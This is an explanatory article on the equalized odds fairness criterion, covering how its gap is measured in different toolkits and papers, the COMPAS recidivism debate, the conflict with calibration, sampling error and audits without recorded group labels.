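# Equalized odds: what the fairness criterion requires, how its gap is measured, and how the gap depends on a classifier's features

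## What equalized odds requires and how the gap is measured

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are procedures, now mostly learned from data, that sort people into categories such as "lend" and "don't lend". Roughly, it requires a classifier to make mistakes at the same rates in every protected group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because two simpler approaches didn't work. Hiding race or sex from the classifier fails because other data on file often reveal the group. Requiring equal acceptance rates has other problems, discussed below.

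A binary classifier takes a person's features, meaning whatever is on file about them, such as income or past jobs, and produces a label Ŷ, either 1 or 0. The actual outcome Y is the thing it tries to predict, for instance whether an applicant would repay a loan. The protected attribute, or group, G is the characteristic across which someone wants to compare the classifier's errors. Two rates describe how the classifier treats a group:

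- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with actual outcome 1 whom the classifier labels 1. One minus the TPR is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with actual outcome 0 whom the classifier labels 1.

Hardt and his co-authors define equalized odds as conditional independence: Ŷ and G are independent given Y. In other words, once you know that an applicant would in fact repay, learning the applicant's group tells you nothing further about whether the classifier said yes, and likewise for an applicant who would default. For yes-or-no outcomes and two groups A and D, this amounts to two equalities:

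Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = D, Y = 1), so the TPRs match;

The false positive rate is the same for groups A and D: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = D, Y = 0).

The independence version is more general because it also covers numerical scores and outcomes with more than two values. If a score is independent of the group given the outcome, any single cut-off applied to everyone gives a classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

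The same paper defines a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs but not equal FPRs. The reasoning is that outcome 1 is often the "advantaged" one (repaying, graduating, doing well in the job), so it matters most that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. Equal opportunity doesn't constrain how the classifier treats people who would default. Because it has one fewer constraint, it usually reduces accuracy less than equalized odds does.

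(A warning about names. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, call equalized odds "separation", and "disparate mistreatment" is another alias. Also, "odds" in statistics normally means a probability divided by its complement, and nobody here computes any of those.)

### Two hundred applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for something, 100 from each group, and a classifier decides whom to accept.

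| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 12 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 24 |
| Base rate (share qualified) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| TPR | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| FPR | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The classifier violates both equalities. It rejects 40% of qualified applicants from D and 20% of those from A, and it accepts unqualified applicants more often in D than in A. It is therefore worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified applicants in D, rather than simply harsher on D.

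This example treats these 200 people as the whole population rather than a sample, a simplification Hardt and colleagues also make. It matters because D's TPR is calculated from only 20 people, so accepting one more of them would change it by 0.05. In a real sample of this size, chance could account for a good part of the difference.

The meaning of a false positive also depends on which outcome is labeled 1. In loan default or crime prediction, people commonly label the bad outcome 1, so a false positive harms the person instead of benefiting them. Barocas and co-authors call this a frequent source of confusion. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the example doesn't affect whether the classifier satisfies equalized odds, because it only exchanges the two differences (0.2 and 0.1). The equal opportunity gap, however, changes from 0.2 to 0.1, because the criterion now compares applicants with the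 other outcome.

### Demographic parity and calibration

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups and does not depend on the actual outcome. In the example the rates are 0.50 and 0.36, a difference of 0.14.

Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, have two complaints about it. Imagine a lender who accepts the 50 qualified applicants in A and 50 *unqualified* ones in D. The acceptance rates match perfectly, and the TPRs are 1 and 0. Now imagine a flawless classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people, 50 in A and 20 in D. It violates demographic parity by 0.3, though it makes no errors at all. These two cases also settle how the criteria relate logically: neither implies the other. (Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a page in the user guide of a popular Python toolkit, describes equalized odds as "stricter" than demographic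 parity. That's wrong, as the flawless classifier shows.)

There is still a tight arithmetical link between them, which *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) derives in an appendix:

acceptance rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

For D, this gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, which matches its acceptance rate. The difference in acceptance rates therefore combines the differences in TPR, FPR and base rate. If each difference is weighted by the two-group average of the term it multiplies, they contribute 0.07, −0.065 and 0.135, for a total of 0.14. Almost all of the total comes from the base rates because the TPR and FPR contributions nearly cancel, so the acceptance rates alone don't show how the groups' error rates differ.

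What if the classifier did satisfy equalized odds? Give D the same rates as A, 0.8 and 0.2, and D's acceptance rate *falls* to 0.32. The difference in acceptance rates grows from 0.14 to 0.18. In general, when the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the formula collapses to

difference in acceptance rates = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

This product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, so it is no better than chance at telling them apart. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a graphical argument. The product also can't exceed the difference in base rates, here 0.3. So equalized odds brings acceptance rates closer together than the actual outcomes are, but doesn't fully equalize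 them. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) works out this relationship in more detail.

A score is calibrated within each group if, in every group, a fraction r of the people with score r have outcome 1. A score of 0.7 then means a 70% chance for everyone who has it. The example has no score, but a close analogue is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified, which is 40 of 50 in A and 12 of 36 in D. Calibration compares outcomes among people with the same score, while equalized odds compares predictions among people with the same outcome, and the two generally can't both hold when base rates differ. Barocas and co-authors point out that ordinary training for accuracy often yields a score that is roughly calibrated by group, even when nobody aims for it. Such training seldom produces equalized odds.

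### Four ways to get one number

A real classifier almost never satisfies equalized odds exactly, so people want to know how far off it is. That takes some way of combining two differences. Subtracting D from A, the TPR difference in the example is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the FPR difference is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Four combinations are in use:

- The **maximum gap** is the larger of the two absolute differences: 0.2.
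- The **half-sum gap** is half of one absolute difference plus half of the other: 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.
- The **plain sum** adds the absolute differences: 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.
- The **signed average** keeps the minus signs: (0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.05.

So the same 200 decisions yield values from 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the measure. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) uses the half-sum, which is what "the gap" means from here on unless stated otherwise. Its formula has false negative rates in place of TPRs, but the absolute difference is the same. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses the plain sum and calls it "equalized odds distance". *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) also uses the plain sum, and extends it to more than two groups by taking the highest rate minus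 the lowest. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports the maximum.

The maximum gap, the half-sum and the plain sum are each zero exactly when both differences are zero, but they can respond differently when only one difference shrinks. Suppose D's FPR falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the TPRs don't change. The half-sum drops from 0.15 to 0.1, but the maximum stays at 0.2, which is the TPR difference.

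The plain sum is always twice the half-sum, but the maximum can't be converted exactly, because it can be anywhere from one to two times the half-sum. Kenfack and colleagues report an average maximum gap of 0.145 for TabPFNv2.5, a pretrained model for data in tables, over 120 prediction tasks built from US census surveys. The average half-sum for the same results would be between about 0.07 and 0.145. A comparison of gaps from different papers can therefore be off by a factor of two if the papers use different formulas.

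The signed average differs because its two terms can cancel. If the classifier accepted 32 of D's unqualified applicants instead of 24, D's FPR would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, and the differences would become 0.2 and −0.2. The half-sum gap would rise to 0.2, but the signed average would fall to zero.

The differences in true and false positive rates cancel, at least partly, whenever a classifier is less accurate in one group. It rejects more of that group's qualified members and accepts more of its unqualified members, so the two differences have opposite signs. If a classifier is instead more lenient to one group, accepting more of both its qualified and unqualified members, the differences have the same sign and the signed average captures them in full. The signed average therefore measures a difference in leniency but largely misses a difference in accuracy, which is a large part of what equalized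 odds was meant to catch.

### What the toolkits report

Most people measure the gap with a function from a software package, so the packages' conventions matter. The table lists the versions in the current documentation of Fairlearn, AIF360 (another open-source Python toolkit), the R package yardstick (*Equalized odds*), and Holistic AI (*holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*). The last column gives the result for the 200 applicants, with D as the "unprivileged" group where a function requires one.

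| Function | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, `equalized_odds_difference` (default) | maximum gap | 0.2 |
| Fairlearn, the same with `agg='mean'` | half-sum gap | 0.15 |
| AIF360, `equalized_odds_difference` | maximum gap | 0.2 |
| AIF360, `average_abs_odds_difference` | half-sum gap | 0.15 |
| AIF360, `average_odds_difference` | signed average, unprivileged minus privileged | −0.05 |
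| yardstick, `equalized_odds` | maximum gap | 0.2 |
| Holistic AI, `average_odds_diff` | signed average, first group minus second | 0.05 |

In both of the big Python toolkits, "equalized odds difference" means the maximum gap. "Average odds difference" is more confusing. AIF360's name for the half-sum differs from its name for the signed average only by the added "abs", and its separate interface for users of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, calls the half-sum `average_odds_error`. That interface's entry for the signed average includes the line "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds", which is false whenever nonzero differences cancel. A user pointed this out in April 2024 on AIF360's *Issues* page, in an entry whose title calls the metric "wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation".

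Holistic AI's documentation goes further and treats scores from −0.1 to 0.1 as acceptable. The example's classifier scores 0.05, which is within that range, though it rejects qualified applicants from D twice as often as qualified applicants from A. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* page likewise equates a score of 0 with equal odds. It lists the possible values as 0 to 1 but also explains what a negative value means, so a reader may have to test the software to find out what it computes.

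Fairlearn's developers discussed this in the thread *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, after a contributor suggested adding an average. One of them noticed that AIF360's average lets differences with opposite signs cancel. Another was surprised and asked, "isn't that the whole point of considering the FPR and TPR separately". They settled on averaging absolute values. One developer was still uneasy, because a very good result on one rate can make up for a very bad one on the other, and recommended looking at the two rates separately. That is probably the best way to judge a single classifier, since the two signed differences fit on one line and show which rate differs and in which direction. A single number is handy for ranking many classifiers.

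Fairlearn also has a ratio version, which divides the lower rate by the higher one for both TPR and FPR and by default returns the smaller result. A value of 1 would mean equality. Here the TPR ratio is 0.75 and the FPR ratio is about 0.67, so it returns 0.67. The FPR disparity is larger by this measure, whereas the TPR disparity was larger when measured by the maximum gap.

Published formulas need the same care. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for reducing unfairness across 44 datasets and defines an "Equalized Odds Difference" in its appendix. The formula contains only the TPR difference, so it measures the equal-opportunity gap. For the 200 applicants, it gives 0.2, the same as the maximum gap, which hides the missing FPR term. If D's FPR were 0.6, the maximum gap would be 0.4 and the formula would still give 0.2. The omission may well be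 a slip in the write-up and not in the code.

### A zero gap is easy to get

A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so its gap is zero. Hardt and colleagues consider this a major advantage over demographic parity. A nearly perfect classifier also has a small gap, because if both groups have a TPR of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 0.05, neither rate can differ between them by more than 0.05.

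But a classifier that rejects everyone also has a gap of zero. Its TPR is 0 in both groups and so is its FPR. Accepting everyone works equally well, and so does tossing the same coin for each applicant. For the 200 applicants:

| Classifier | Correct decisions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 0 |
| The example's classifier | 148 | 0.15 |
| Reject everyone | 130 | 0 |
| Accept everyone | 70 | 0 |

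So a small gap does not indicate whether a classifier is useful, and a gap reported without the classifier's accuracy is almost meaningless.

A zero gap also doesn't guarantee equal overall accuracy. Hardt and colleagues write that the criterion "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics", which is true among the qualified and among the unqualified taken separately, but not necessarily for each group as a whole. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, the classifier would classify 75% of A and 84% of D correctly, because D has a larger share of unqualified applicants and this classifier is more often right about them.

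Features are never good enough for perfect prediction, and when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates in the two groups. Forcing those rates to match makes predictions worse for some group than they could have been, which seems unfair. Barocas and co-authors take this objection seriously, but reply that unequal error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, often a group that was already badly off, and that measuring them gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data. Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that under equalized odds, poor prediction for one group becomes the lender's problem. The argument is reasonable, but it only applies to a lender who needs accuracy, because one who doesn't can satisfy the criterion by rejecting every applicant.

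### An oblivious test

Every number so far came from eight counts: for each group, how many qualified and unqualified people the classifier accepted and rejected. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, which those eight counts describe. Checking such a criterion requires no information about the features or how the classifier uses them.

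Demographic parity is also oblivious, and so is calibration if the score replaces the predicted label. Oblivious criteria are useful because companies often keep their features and formulas secret, so an outsider may have only decisions and outcomes to work with. Going beyond the counts also requires judging whether a given feature is a legitimate reason for a decision or a stand-in for race, which takes assumptions about causes that Hardt and colleagues wanted to avoid. But an oblivious criterion cannot distinguish two classifiers with the same eight counts, even if one relies on repayment history and the other on postcode.

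The test requires knowing each person's group, even when the classifier doesn't use it. A lender who refuses to record race can't check for equalized odds across races. The test also requires each person's actual outcome, and it treats the recorded outcome as correct. Suppose "qualified" in the example means "received a good review from a manager", and the managers underrate people from D. Then some of the 80 applicants from D recorded as unqualified are in fact qualified, some of the 24 decisions counted as false positives are correct, and lowering D's FPR to 0.2 would mean rejecting more of these qualified applicants.

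## COMPAS: measuring the gap in a recidivism score

COMPAS is a risk assessment that Northpointe sold to American courts and jails. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. The main score predicts recidivism, defined here as a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that scores like this inform decisions about who goes free at every stage of a criminal case, starting with the size of the bond. ProPublica also found that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants, and the debate that followed is still the standard test case for equalized odds.

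### The error rates in Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. The reporters matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth (a check of 400 cases found that 3.75% were matched incorrectly). They counted a defendant as a recidivist if he or she was arrested again within two years, not including traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. After they dropped people with less than two years of records, 7,214 remained, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

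COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Didn't reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
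| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| Precision | 0.630 | 0.591 |

Precision, in the last row, is the share of flagged people who did reoffend. Outcome 1 is the bad outcome here, so a false positive is someone COMPAS flagged who then had no new arrest. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. The FPRs differ by 0.214 and the FNRs by 0.197, which gives a half-sum gap of 0.206 and a maximum gap of 0.214.

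The signed average is also 0.206 in size, because the TPR and the FPR are both higher for Black defendants and so the two differences don't cancel. The gap comes mainly from higher scores for Black defendants, both among people who reoffended and among people who didn't. Worse accuracy in one group isn't the main cause, since COMPAS correctly classifies 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white ones.

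The gap persists at a higher cut-off. When ProPublica flagged only the "high" scores, the FPRs fell to 16% and 5%. The difference was about half as large as before, but the ratio grew from roughly two to three.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contains too many recidivists, because ProPublica didn't apply the same two-year rule to them as to everyone else. Correcting this lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The FPR and FNR barely change, since each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Precision, however, depends on the proportion of recidivists. If the overall error rates stay the same and the base rate drops to 36.2%, precision for all defendants falls from 0.61 to about 0.52. The mistake therefore affects the precision figures Northpointe used to defend COMPAS more than the error rates ProPublica used to criticize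 it.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe replied that error rates are the wrong comparison because a judge doesn't know who will reoffend. The judge needs to know how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, and whether that likelihood depends on race. By that standard COMPAS did fairly well. Its precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. ProPublica's own ranking test, which measures how often, in a pair of defendants, the one who reoffended had the higher score, gave 62.3% and 62.5%, respectively.

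"About equally predictive" is a fair but inexact description. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, and chance is an unlikely explanation with about 1,500 people in each of these low-scoring groups. High scores were also less predictive for women than for men. Of those with a high score, 48% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

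(Northpointe also complained about ProPublica's low accuracy figures. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* puts these down to one model that included people with less than two years of follow-up. The table above leaves those people out.)

### Why precision and error rates can't both be equal

The two sides were measuring fairness by different criteria, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed with a little algebra that COMPAS could not have satisfied both.

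Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR), and the number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is true positives divided by all positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR).

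With the COMPAS counts:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448.
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235.

The identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction, so this only confirms the arithmetic. Now suppose a better tool had a precision of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.38 in both groups. The last two factors would then be the same for both groups, and the FPRs would be 0.44 for Black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. Their ratio is 1.63, the same as the ratio of 1.059 to 0.649. This ratio depends only on the base rates, so a better model would not change it as long as precision and FNR were each equal across the groups.

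If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, the precision of a flag would be 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same flag differently depending on race. Chouldechova calculates that matching the FPRs while holding precision at the white level would require raising the Black FNR to about 0.7, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend.

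There are exceptions, but none would help a court. If the tool never flags anyone wrongly, precision is 1 and the FPR is 0 in both groups, whatever the base rates. If it never flags an actual reoffender, the TPR is 0 in both groups and precision is 0 or undefined. The conflict also disappears if the base rates are equal.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and the average score of people who don't reoffend is also the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

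A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Balance means that x is the same in both groups, and so is y. But if x and 1 − y aren't zero, their ratio has to be p / (1 − p), which is 1.06 for Black defendants in Broward County and 0.65 for white ones. The same x and y can't give both ratios, so x must be 0 and y must be 1, which means a score of 0 for everyone who won't reoffend and 1 for everyone who will. Kleinberg et al. also show that if the conditions hold approximately, then prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal. They don't recommend giving up any particular condition.

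### One threshold, two risk distributions

Because the criteria conflict, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equal error rates should be given up. They think a difference in error rates would be poor evidence of unfair treatment even if the criteria were compatible.

Suppose a court has 100 defendants from the east of a county and 100 from the west. Each defendant's risk is either 60% or 20%, the risk estimates are exactly right, and the judge detains everyone above 50%, no matter where they live.

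| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants with 20% risk | 50 | 80 |
| Detained, would have reoffended | 30 | 12 |
| Detained, would not have | 20 | 8 |
| Released, reoffended | 10 | 16 |
| Released, didn't reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| FPR | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| FNR | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The half-sum gap is 0.27, larger than the one for COMPAS, even though the judge applied one rule to everybody and the estimates contain no error. The gap exists because more of the East's defendants are above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether there is discrimination depends on where the threshold lies for each group, but an error rate is an average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it.

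To match the FPRs, the judge would have to detain 20 of the West's low-risk defendants, of whom 16 would never have reoffended, or else release about 33 of the East's 50 high-risk ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel do a similar calculation with the Broward data on violent crime, where the base rates are 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white ones. They suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes the best threshold 25%. Given that tradeoff, the best way to equalize FPRs is to use a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The 2018 text assigns the 17% to Black defendants. This must be a slip, since lowering their threshold would raise their already higher FPR, and the text later describes the white threshold as too strict.) White defendants with a 20% risk would then go to jail, while Black defendants with a 28% risk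 would go home, possibly to the neighborhoods where their victims live.

They also point out that an FPR can fall for bad reasons. Suppose the court lost the information that distinguishes the East's defendants by risk. Everyone there would get the average risk of 40%, so nobody would be above 50%, and the FPR would drop from 0.33 to 0. In the Broward data, the FPRs become equal once the predictions for Black defendants are barely better than random. Or suppose the police start arresting people in the East for minor drug offenses, and the court releases 60 new low-risk defendants who don't reoffend. This makes nobody better off, but it halves the East's FPR, from 20 in 60 to 20 in 120.

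Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds pushes decision makers to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that in Broward County the data on that group were no worse. They found an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a much longer version of their paper with the same title, sorts fairness criteria into two families. Equalized odds belongs to the family that restricts disparities in the results of decisions.

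The main defense of error rates is that the errors still harm real people. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a flagged defendant gets a longer penalty than an unflagged one. Among people who wouldn't have reoffended, the two groups' average penalties differ by the extra penalty times the difference in FPRs. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County would serve on average 6.4 days more than white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about scores, writing that the non-reoffenders in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

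Long criminal records don't fully explain the difference in FPRs, which persists among defendants with few prior offenses and among those charged with misdemeanors. Among non-reoffenders, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of priors and severity of the charge. This doesn't refute the infra-marginality argument, because rearrest rates may differ between Black and white defendants who match on all of these factors.

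The critics' argument also counts against Northpointe. Precision is an average over everyone above the threshold, so it shifts with the risk distribution just as the FPR does. It is also easy to produce scores that are calibrated but unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by zip code alone. If Black and white applicants within a zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn down creditworthy Black applicants who live in zip codes with high default rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to apply one threshold to the best available risk estimates. This rule assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, which they acknowledge may not hold.

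On balance, the objection is right that a gap of 0.2 doesn't show that COMPAS holds Black defendants to a stricter standard, since a perfectly consistent rule can produce a gap of 0.27. But the gap does measure how unevenly mistakes fall on people who wouldn't have reoffended, and people lose days to those mistakes even when the risk estimates are better justified.

### Rearrest isn't reoffending

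Everyone in this dispute used a new arrest as a stand-in for a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many of the "non-reoffenders" in the table probably did reoffend. This makes the error rates less accurate, and it also biases the comparison between the groups if police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other.

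It's also hard to tell in advance whether correcting the labels would raise or lower the gap. Suppose that 149 of the white defendants in the "didn't reoffend, low score" row, about a tenth of all white non-reoffenders, committed a crime and weren't caught. Moving them to the correct row raises the white FPR from 0.235 to 0.261 and the white FNR from 0.477 to 0.547. The difference in FPRs shrinks, but the difference in FNRs grows by more, so the half-sum gap rises from 0.206 to 0.228.

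Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offense often face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor drug crimes. They say researchers therefore prefer to predict arrests for violence, where they expect less distortion. ProPublica also tested COMPAS's separate score for violent recidivism. Its half-sum gap was 0.22, so the gap isn't confined to drug arrests.

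### How much of a gap is chance?

So far the COMPAS gap has been a plain number, 0.206. But the defendants of 2013 and 2014 are a sample of the people whom a county like this might score, and another two years would have given a somewhat different result. A rate r that comes from n people has a variance of about r(1 − r)/n:

| | People | Rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, Black defendants | 1,795 | 0.448 | 0.000138 |
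| FPR, white defendants | 1,488 | 0.235 | 0.000121 |
| FNR, Black defendants | 1,901 | 0.280 | 0.000106 |
| FNR, white defendants | 966 | 0.477 | 0.000258 |

Each rate comes from different people, so the variances add up, to 0.000623. The half-sum gap is half the total of two differences, which makes its standard error half the square root of that, or 0.0125. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors: 0.18 to 0.23. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for this gap. (The interval doesn't allow for bad record matching or for the problem with arrests.)

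Most audits don't have thousands of people per group. If the 200 applicants from the previous section were a sample, the same method would give an interval of −0.04 to 0.44 for the difference in TPRs. The interval is this wide mainly because group D has only 20 qualified applicants.

Small groups also bias the measured gap upward, and averaging over many audits doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the classifier has a true TPR of 0.7 and a true FPR of 0.25 in both groups. In any one sample the observed TPRs will differ a little, sometimes in favor of A and sometimes in favor of D. The *signed* difference averages to zero over many samples, but the gap uses absolute differences, so an error in either direction makes it larger. If the sampling error is roughly normal, the average absolute difference is about 0.8 standard errors. For groups the size of A and D, a classifier with no true gap would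 show an average half-sum gap of 0.08 and an average maximum gap of 0.115. The example's half-sum gap was 0.15, about twice that average.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common measures of disparity have this upward bias, which can mislead people who compare disparities across different attributes. An attribute that splits people into many small groups will tend to show a larger disparity than one that splits them into two large groups. Lum et al. proposed a correction, and when they applied it to one real dataset, the differences that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

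Auditors now often report intervals, which can be very wide. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates methods for reducing unfairness in early warning systems whose vendors control the model. In its test data, the 42 people of unknown gender have a TPR of 0.667, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.88. Recalibrating the scores raises their FPR from 0.125 to 0.292, but the rates imply that only 24 of them have outcome 0, so the increase amounts to four people.

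The usual way to get such intervals is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recomputes the gap each time. It works poorly for small groups, where the intervals are needed most. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that many resamples of a small group contain no one in some category, such as positive predictions, which makes the intervals off-center and too narrow. The paper uses the normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian method when any count is in single digits. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also turns to Bayesian modeling, for audits that combine attributes such as race, sex and age and so produce many groups, most of them nearly empty.

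*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports the maximum gap by ethnicity for classifiers that predict which legal articles a document involves. The gap is 0.456 for one article, with an interval from 0.158 to 0.789, and 0.040 for another, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.145. Neither interval includes zero, but that isn't evidence of a real gap, because an absolute difference can't be negative and random resampling almost never makes it exactly zero. The second estimate is near the bottom of its interval, as one would expect if resampling adds noise that pushes the gap up. The paper's conclusion that its fairness method makes no detectable difference is sensibly based on comparing the intervals with and without the method, which overlap heavily.

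*Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and checked whether they still passed or failed an audit that limits the gap to 0.05. In one set of comparisons, 6 of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained 0.05 flipped, and none of the other 43 did. One of the paper's audits compares TPRs between racial groups with 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, from 38 and 24 patients, which is so few that numerical rounding can change the verdict.

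### When nobody recorded the group

Auditors often can't compute any of this because no one recorded which group each person belongs to, sometimes for privacy reasons and sometimes because it didn't seem necessary. For example, a public competition to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays used images that dozens of radiologists had labeled by hand, but the data didn't include the patients' age, sex or race.

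A common workaround, used by American lenders and health researchers, is to estimate race from surname and address and then compute the disparity from the estimated probabilities. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the resulting error. It is small when the average probabilities are close to the true group shares, as they tend to be for the better methods in the general population, but it can be substantial otherwise.

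Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed that nobody can determine the true gap without strong assumptions or data that record group and outcome together. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023) therefore ask how large the gap could be. They assume one dataset with features and groups, and another with features and outcomes. Someone trains a group predictor on the first dataset and measures how often it is wrong. The auditor then applies it to the second and computes the TPR and FPR of each *predicted* group.

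Suppose A and D in the example of 200 applicants are now predicted groups. The predictor is 98% accurate: it has put two people from D into A and two people from A into D, and no one knows which. The measured difference in TPRs is 40/50 − 12/20 = 0.2, but these four mistakes mean the true difference could be anything from 0.06 to 0.34. It is largest if all four people are qualified, the classifier rejected the two who really belong to D, and it accepted the two who really belong to A. Moving them to the correct groups then gives 42/50 − 10/20 = 0.34. The difference is smallest if all four are qualified but the classifier accepted the two from D and rejected the two from A, which gives 38/50 − 14/20 = 0.06.

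Bharti and colleagues prove a general formula for this. When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, it reduces to

largest possible TPR difference = measured difference + u × (1/a + 1/d),

where u is the share of all people whom the predictor wrongly puts into A (and likewise into D), and a and d are the shares of all people who are qualified and in predicted group A or D. Here that is 0.2 + 0.01 × (1/0.25 + 1/0.10) = 0.34, as before. The version for FPRs uses the unqualified applicants and gives 0.165. Each bound is tight, meaning that some arrangement of the mistakes reaches it. They can't both be reached at once in this example, though, because the same four people can't be both qualified and unqualified. Averaging them to get a bound on the half-sum gap gives 0.25, which is valid but too pessimistic.

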